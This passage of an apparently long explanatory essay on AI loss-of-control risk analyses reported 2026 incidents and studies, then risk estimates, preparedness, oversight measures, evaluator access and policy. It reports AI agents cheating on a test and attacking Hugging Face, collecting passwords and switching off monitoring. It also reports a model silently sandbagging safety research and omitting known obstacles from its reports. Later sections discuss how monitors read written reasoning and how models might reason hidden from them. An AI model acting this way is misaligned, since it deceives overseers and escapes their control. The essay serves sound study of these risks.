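The July breach fits this explanation well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer, which they had found by cheating. But some had read about the test online and expected the grader to check how they had got the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to look for a better solution. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the continued attacks did not raise their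 scores.

This is also real-world evidence of the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. Forlini quotes a similar explanation that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in September. When the scoring program doesn't detect a successful cheat, it still rewards the model, which makes the next cheat more likely.

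Mowshowitz doesn't find over-persistence reassuring, because he considers it an early form of instrumental convergence. He has a point, since Omohundro's chess robot also sought power only as a means of playing chess. In July, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is close to what the theory predicts.

The two explanations mainly differ in their predictions. If an agent is only too persistent, it is dangerous while it is stuck on a task, and developers could make it safer by rewarding it for giving up. If it has a goal that outlasts the task, it might behave well for years while waiting for a good opportunity to pursue it. The incidents fit the first explanation much better. The agents took large risks for no benefit, got in one another's way, and wrote openly about what they were doing, which an agent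 waiting for an opportunity would avoid. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents had found problems but no evidence of self-preservation or scheming, according to Blockchain News.

The monitoring cases are harder to classify. An experiment could help by having agents copy many programs that contain both monitors and other parts that look equally dispensable. If the agents removed monitors more often than the other parts, carelessness wouldn't explain the difference. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

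A finding from November is even harder to explain as excessive effort. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matching programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work on capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities work, and it usually gave no sign that it was holding back. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, calls silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most misaligned thing a model could do. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, sees no evidence of strategy and suggests that the model finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits Williams's explanation better than a plan to weaken safety research. Either way, the practical problem is serious, because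 developers hope to use models like Astra to make later models safer.

### Are newer models better aligned?

Companies have made measurable progress. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* that this cut covert rule-breaking about 30-fold, although some serious failures remained. The same year, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's and found that none were "egregiously misaligned", but all showed some worrying behaviour in simulations. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

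The improvement looks much larger in some tests than in others. In a test modelled on the July breach, the rate of misbehaviour OpenAI measured fell from 55% for Sol to zero for Astra. In more realistic work settings, it fell only by a factor of two to three. Astra may have learned to avoid the particular mistake covered by the first test, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of these results.

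November's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading checks of its written reasoning, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on an OpenAI article from December 3, describes a study of models that reason a lot about how someone will grade them. These models followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may take a warning less seriously, just as people tend to ignore a fire drill.

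Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong at each step, it would do so in about 1% of 100-step tasks but 63% of 10,000-step tasks. In July, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a model built for long-running work because the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

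### Which parts of the argument have support?

Good evidence now supports the first step in the argument for loss of control, that training can give a system a different goal from the intended one. Højmark and colleagues observed reward-seeking during the training of a frontier model, and the July breach shows that related behaviour can cause harm outside the laboratory. But this goal is fairly modest, and a system trying to get a high score on its current task is less dangerous than one with goals for the wider world.

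The evidence on whether greater capability corrects such goals is mixed, and nobody has shown that it does so by itself. In o3, reward-seeking grew during the training that made the model more capable. Astra is more capable than Sol and behaves better in most tests, but the better behavior is probably due more to OpenAI's work on alignment than to its work on capability.

Experiments and incidents partly support the claim that AI systems will seek power as a means to other goals. Agents have gathered passwords, taken control of computers and switched off monitoring while working on ordinary tasks. Evidence that agents resist shutdown comes mainly from staged tests, and no published incident shows an agent pursuing a hidden goal from one task to the next.

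There is no direct evidence for the last step, that such a system could defeat human attempts to stop it. The known harm so far is tiny compared with the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's argument. The agents of 2026 took some data and spent someone else's cryptocurrency. But they also broke into several well-defended systems and went largely unnoticed for about ten weeks, which few people would have expected of AI agents a year earlier.

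## Why stay alert when evidence is incomplete and earlier alarms proved false?

The incidents of 2026 did little lasting harm, and people have been warning about AI for years. Sceptics reasonably ask how many warnings must prove false before we can ignore new ones.

### The case against the alarm

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon meant his prediction as a promise, but warnings about AI also depend on forecasts of what it will be able to do.

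The warnings also have a poor record. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no major harm followed. In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. The companies did not pause, and people have not lost control of civilisation.

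Sceptics also think the alarm serves the companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed in a public post that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people saw the post as "fear marketing", weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A commentary on ITWeb, a South African technology site, argues that companies promising extraordinary capabilities can make themselves indispensable advisers on their own regulation. It adds that talk of superintelligence can draw attention away from insecure products, surveillance and the use of electricity and water. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints that discrimination, privacy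 and labour rights are being neglected.

Commercial interest probably explains some of the alarm, since calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But it poorly explains Coxon's decision to leave or Hubinger's post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, a statement few companies would use to promote themselves. The worry about distraction is more serious, but the remedies overlap. The ITWeb commentary calls for independent testing, incident reporting and clarity about who can halt a launch, as do many people who worry about loss of control.

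False alarms count more heavily against later warnings when they gave a higher probability of disaster. If ten independent warnings each correctly report a 5% chance of disaster, there is a 60% chance that all ten pass without one. If each reports a 50% chance, the chance of that is only about one in a thousand, so if it happens, people should stop trusting whoever issued the warnings. OpenAI's 2019 announcement and the 2023 letter gave neither a probability nor a date, which is a fault because no outcome could have shown that they were wrong.

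The worry about GPT-2 also turned out to be early rather than mistaken. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented. Simon expected too much of AI, but most forecasters in recent years have underestimated it.

### What does a safe record show?

In 1912 the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. Suppose the chicken estimates its risk with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of being killed the next day at 1/(n + 2) after n safe days. The estimate is one in three after one day and about 1% after 100 days, and it is lowest on the day the chicken dies. The meals that lowered the estimate also brought the chicken's death closer by fattening it for slaughter.

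Something similar could happen with AI, because companies become more willing to build a stronger model and give it more permissions each time one causes no disaster. But the chicken's story alone isn't a reason to expect disaster, since anyone could tell it about bridges or the sunrise. The chicken would have needed a reason to expect a change, such as knowing why farmers keep chickens. With AI, the reasons are its growing capability and the argument that a system with the wrong goal might behave well until it expects to win. Someone who rejects that argument can fairly give the safe record more weight.

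Even then, the record covers only the four years since ChatGPT came out. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were constant, four years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 53% a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade works out to more than about 1% a year. At 1% a year, four years would pass without a catastrophe 96% of the time, so the record so far is almost no evidence against a risk of that size.

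Hubinger also expects the risk to come later. MyJoyOnline reports that he called the risk from existing models low and was worried about models that can improve themselves. Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The absence of a catastrophe so far is what both the sceptics and most of the worried researchers predicted. (For extinction there is a further problem, which is that nobody will ever be around to observe a record that includes it.)

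A safe record is good evidence when it covers many cases, when future cases will resemble them, and when people would have noticed any failures. Commercial aviation meets all three conditions, because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, next year's flights will be much like this year's, and crashes are hard to miss. The billions of conversations people have had with current chatbots are similarly good evidence that the same chatbots won't cause a catastrophe next week. They are weaker evidence about a new model or about agents with more freedom, especially since OpenAI's agents broke rules for weeks before anyone understood what was happening.

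The absence of a disaster so far is also evidence against predictions that one would have happened by now. A person who thought in 2023 that a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 would probably kill everyone should have changed their mind. Smaller failures are evidence too. If agents had progressed from tasks lasting minutes to tasks lasting a week without breaking into a system to get a better score, that would have been real evidence against the argument that humans could lose control of AI.

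### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

Successful preparation can remove the evidence that it was needed. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Y2K bug. To save memory, many older programs stored years as two digits. A program calculating the length of a loan made in 1998 and due in 2003 would subtract 98 from 03 and get minus 95 years. Organisations spent years finding and repairing such code, at a cost of about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

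A quiet New Year doesn't show whether the repairs were needed, because we would expect one whether they worked or were unnecessary. Places that prepared less are more informative. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea, along with many small businesses, started late or did little, yet had few serious problems. He concluded that much of the money was wasted and that organisations could have fixed many systems after they failed.

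Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on old custom software and benefited from products that suppliers had already corrected for American customers. The repairs also missed some harmful faults, including one that made a hospital computer in Britain miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Most plausibly, repairs to banking and other critical systems prevented real trouble, while much of the checking elsewhere wasn't worth its cost.

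In 2025, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. No such attack followed. In the randomised trial with novices, mid-2025 models gave at most modest help even without misuse filters, so the safeguards probably stopped few attacks by novices, if any. Adding them was still reasonable, because the companies had to decide before they had that result.

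Y2K was easier to test for than the risks of AI because engineers knew the cause and the date, so they could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Nobody can run such a test on an AI system that hasn't been built yet. The paradox is also easy to abuse, since people can credit a useless precaution with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. Anyone who says a precaution prevented a disaster needs to explain what would have happened without it.

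### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before they have this kind of hindsight. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Measures adopted early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capability could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

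That first edition of the report, by 96 experts, had the same problem. The experts finished writing on December 5, 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had until recently thought was out of reach. He had to add a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

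The 2026 edition puts more weight on the danger that ineffective policies become entrenched when adopted too early. It also argues that evidence may not arrive in time because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Five months after this edition came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Companies and governments are developing two kinds of rule that may ease the dilemma. One kind sets out safety measures in advance and applies them when new evidence of danger appears. The other requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. When there is no good evidence either way, the first kind allows the release and the second delays it. The first is therefore better for harms that people can repair afterwards, and the second for harms that they can't.

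### When is it worth preparing early?

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a disaster, and a 50% chance that a clear warning would come in time for people to prevent it. That leaves a 1% chance of a disaster without a usable warning. If early preparation would avert a fifth of these unwarned disasters, it reduces the total risk by

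0.02 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output, the preparation is worth up to $200 billion. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Risk removed (percentage points) | Preparation is worth up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | $200 billion |
| Chance of disaster is 0.1% | 0.01 | $10 billion |
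| Chance of disaster is 10% | 1.00 | $1 trillion |
| Chance of a timely warning is 90% | 0.04 | $40 billion |
| Chance of a timely warning is 10% | 0.36 | $360 billion |
| Preparation averts 2% of unwarned disasters | 0.02 | $20 billion |
| Preparation averts half of them | 0.50 | $500 billion |
| Preparation causes 5% more of them | −0.05 | Less than nothing |

A person can accept the 2% and still have a good reason to wait if they expect plenty of warning or doubt that anyone knows how to prepare. The case in the last row could also happen, for example if a badly designed rule drove careful developers out of the market and left the careless ones.

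But a warning only helps if people act on it. At OpenAI, the agents' operation continued for weeks after one team noticed some of their messages. If people acted on only half of the clear warnings, the 50% in the example would fall to 25%, and early preparation would be worth $300 billion. Waiting also makes less sense for measures that take years, such as training inspectors, than for those a government could adopt in a week.

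### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

People disagree most about the first number in the calculation. The table shows some estimates, which are medians unless it says otherwise.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
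| Domain experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Sceptical group in a follow-up project | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group in that project | The same | 20% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 (personal view) | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |

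The first row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The mean is about three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The wording clearly affected the answers. Another group of researchers in the same survey estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, even though this can't be more likely than AI causing such an outcome in any way at all. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Katja Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but the survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger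 seriously than that its probability is 5%.

The 2022 estimates come from a tournament that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, in which 169 forecasters spent months on their predictions and had incentives to be accurate and persuasive. More discussion didn't change either side's view much in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through their reasons together. The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of about 170.

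The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, from a survey run in May and June 2026. These figures suggest that some of the disagreement is about the speed of progress. Experts think a catastrophe is five times as likely in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as in the slow one. They also give a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such disasters could serve as warnings, but the forecasters mostly expect them to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which might teach people little about controlling a system with the wrong goal.

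Famous people tend to give higher figures. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots would probably end in loss of control within a few decades. These are personal judgements, and journalists are more likely to quote striking ones.

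Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a University College London team asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, other misuse and misinformation were each named about three times as often. The researchers' answers are compatible with the 2023 survey, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, but this adds almost no evidence because the models probably learned it from published estimates.

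None of these numbers is a measurement. Axios notes that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but engineers can estimate a plane's risk from tests and past flights, whereas the 10% for AI partly reflects how little anyone knows. That ignorance doesn't justify assuming the risk is zero. If the other numbers stay the same, early preparation is worth $12 billion at the sceptical group's 0.12% and $2 trillion at the concerned group's 20%. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much to do. Even the sceptics' figure is high enough to justify inexpensive precautions that have a reasonable chance of working.

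### Tiny probabilities, tired listeners and delayed cures

This kind of reasoning can go wrong when the probabilities are tiny and the losses are enormous. In a thought experiment Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. However little Pascal trusts the mugger, a large enough promise would make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similarly, a person who counts 10¹⁶ possible future lives could value a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction at ten million lives, and use that to justify almost anything.

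The calculation above doesn't depend on such numbers. A 2% chance isn't tiny, since people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely in any given year, and $100 trillion counts only losses to people alive now or soon. The objection is stronger against particular projects. If nobody can say how a project would reduce the risk, the size of the disaster is no reason to pay for it. Drastic precautions could also carry a small chance of a terrible result, such as a government using emergency powers over AI to stay in office forever.

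Alarm fatigue is a more practical problem, because people who hear too many warnings stop responding to them. In the example, suppose that raising the alarm early lowers the chance that people heed a later, clear warning from 50% to 40%. The risk after preparation is then 0.96% instead of 0.8%, which removes most of the benefit. If the chance falls to 37.5%, early action doesn't reduce the risk. Warnings do less damage when they include a probability, a date and a description of what would show them to be wrong. People don't stop trusting a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. Much useful preparation, such as improving security, doesn't require a public alarm.

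The hardest objection to answer is that delaying advanced AI could mean losing people it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. If that delay reduced the risk of a disaster that kills everyone by 0.2 percentage points, it would save about 16 million lives on average and be worth it. But if the disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, the same reduction would save only about 1.6 million lives on average, fewer than the delay would lose.

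A long delay therefore needs much stronger evidence than do precautions that hardly slow AI down, such as better security and testing. It would have to reduce the risk greatly, and its supporters would have to say what people would do with the extra time. Delay does less harm when it applies only to the most dangerous systems, because hospitals and laboratories can keep using the models they already have. Moving too fast can also postpone the benefits, since a serious accident could lead governments to restrict useful AI along with dangerous systems.

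## Who is watching for danger, and what can they see?

A warning only helps if someone notices it in time to act. Government inspectors monitor airlines and nuclear plants. AI companies mostly monitor themselves, though two of them gave some outsiders access in October and November 2026. Much of the monitoring focuses on the automation of AI research, because this could make every other danger arrive sooner and be harder to see coming.

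### Signs that people are losing track

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and of the consequences. Their main concern is the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's staff can properly review 2,000 code changes a day, and its AI agents submit 1,500. If the agents then submit eight times as many, the staff can review only a sixth of them. The gap is now large, even though the agents make no more mistakes per change than before.

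AI can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which few human employees would accept. But researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors in it.

The table shows five of the measures.

| Measure | Worrying sign | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-written work, by how closely people reviewed it | More defects get past review | Takes a lot of effort to collect |
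| Share of planted sabotage that monitoring catches | The share falls | Doesn't show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | It grows and human review doesn't | Relies on what staff report |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | The list gets longer | Agents sometimes exceed their permissions |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | It also rises if chips get more expensive |

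Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. For example, it would be a serious concern if AI took part in more major decisions while defects also became more common. Companies may not want to publish such figures, so governments could collect them in confidence and release totals for the whole industry.

None of the measures specifies a value at which a company should stop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that none of them tests whether staff understand the research. The lack of such a test matters because Chan and colleagues themselves define oversight as both understanding and controlling the process.

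### What happened when a company reached its threshold

Company safety frameworks are meant to supply the missing cut-off. In them, a company names a dangerous capability and says what it will do once a model has it. Anthropic, for example, has set thresholds of this kind.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, compressing two years of progress at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year over that period, so two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. If a model crossed this threshold, the company promised to protect it much more strongly against theft, and expected to need a written case that the company had the risks under control.

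In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

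The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, while METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3. A measurement this rough can't show whether a company is above or below the threshold. The result also depends on whether gains from causes other than AI are included, since METR put the total speed-up at about two but credited AI with only part of it.

Crossing a threshold would also have fewer consequences than it once did. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list that includes this complaint. Thresholds can still change what companies do, as when OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. But the company usually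 decides both whether a model has crossed a threshold and how to respond.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Until recently, outside reviewers worked largely from documents and tests. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic report from February, the reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, but they could ask only about what they knew to ask about.

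On October 15, Anthropic went further by giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to internal material. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

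Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, also needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is developing an intermediate level of access that would give evaluators more information than SecureBio gets and let them publish without approval.

These terms are better than those evaluators faced shortly before. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

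OpenAI named four outside assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has the broadest question. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that the company Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also secured the right to say publicly what limited its work.

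In September, Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

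The restriction on informal contact can keep outsiders from learning about important warning signs. Before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' messages, but the company missed their significance. An outsider who could read the company's chat might have recognised it, but one with a narrow question and a list of approved contacts probably wouldn't have heard about the messages.

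### What observers may miss

Even an observer with full access depends on tests, and a test can no longer measure improvement once a model reaches the top of its scale. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already done so on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

Tests of public models also miss the strongest systems, which companies may use internally for months before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Internal models are the right ones to examine, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal work. But such a report soon goes out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month-old report describes models with about a third of the current horizon.

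The written reasoning is especially valuable, because a model often states in it what it is about to do. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to spot sabotage by an AI agent while raising false alarms in only 1.5% of harmless cases. It caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read the agent's reasoning and 54% when it could see only the agent's actions. (A company that ran 100,000 harmless tasks a day would still get 1,500 false alarms, and someone would have to deal with them.)

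*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 study, examines how much a model can work out without a chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. The researchers told Astra to answer immediately and checked that it produced no hidden working. They estimate that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. In an earlier paper that used data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

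The new estimate is rough. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the study's 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve fitted poorly and gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with 2- to 96-hour tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. But even the low end of their range, 8 minutes, is above what they had forecast for 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute independently estimated about 30 minutes for mathematics.

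Solving a half-hour puzzle silently is different from secretly planning an escape, but one reader points out in the discussion under the study that a model on a long task can think silently any number of times. Another replies that up to an hour of hidden thought isn't enough to get past competent monitoring, but doubts that the monitoring will be competent. Some evidence also suggests that harmless-looking text can support hidden work. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, although the numbers had nothing to do with the problems.

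Future designs could move even more of the reasoning out of the text. METR's staff at Anthropic could notice the effects in tests, but they can't inspect the architecture that would cause them.

### How much does a delay buy?

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

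The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run will start with better methods. A waiting period for every new model would do more, because it would slow every round of recursive self-improvement.

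| Waiting period, if kept up throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These numbers come from a model with very wide uncertainty and measure only lost time. Six weeks could be worth more than three days if people use them well. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100.

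Outsiders will find Anthropic's delay hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company knew the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as exempt safety research. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October, before the announcement, that it had put off a training run by more than a month. That earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible, because false statements to investors are illegal, but also makes the delay look less like a new concession.

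### What governments have offered

Amodei's essay asks for laws that would let the US government block a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. It doesn't propose any values for the thresholds. Governments haven't supplied them either, though several made announcements in November:

- Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
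- António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).
- Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, independent checks and disclosure of risks. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would pursue it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

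The leading companies are American, so the position of the United States matters most. Early in November, President Trump told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The administration has preferred voluntary measures. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent evaluators, and Amodei credits the accord with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

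### Should warning signs trigger a slowdown?

Lifland thinks the warning signs are already strong enough. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause research on AI capabilities as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It argues that learning to align superintelligence will probably take many years, while the American lead over China is far shorter, so one country can't gain enough time alone. If China refused and raced ahead, the project would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

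Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, would put the effort into resilience instead. They doubt that anyone can for long prevent AI capabilities from spreading, and they worry that restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone. Faster software repairs, better detection of disease outbreaks and protection for whistleblowers would help no matter who builds the next model, and they don't depend on fine measurements such as whether a speed-up is 1.97 or 2.

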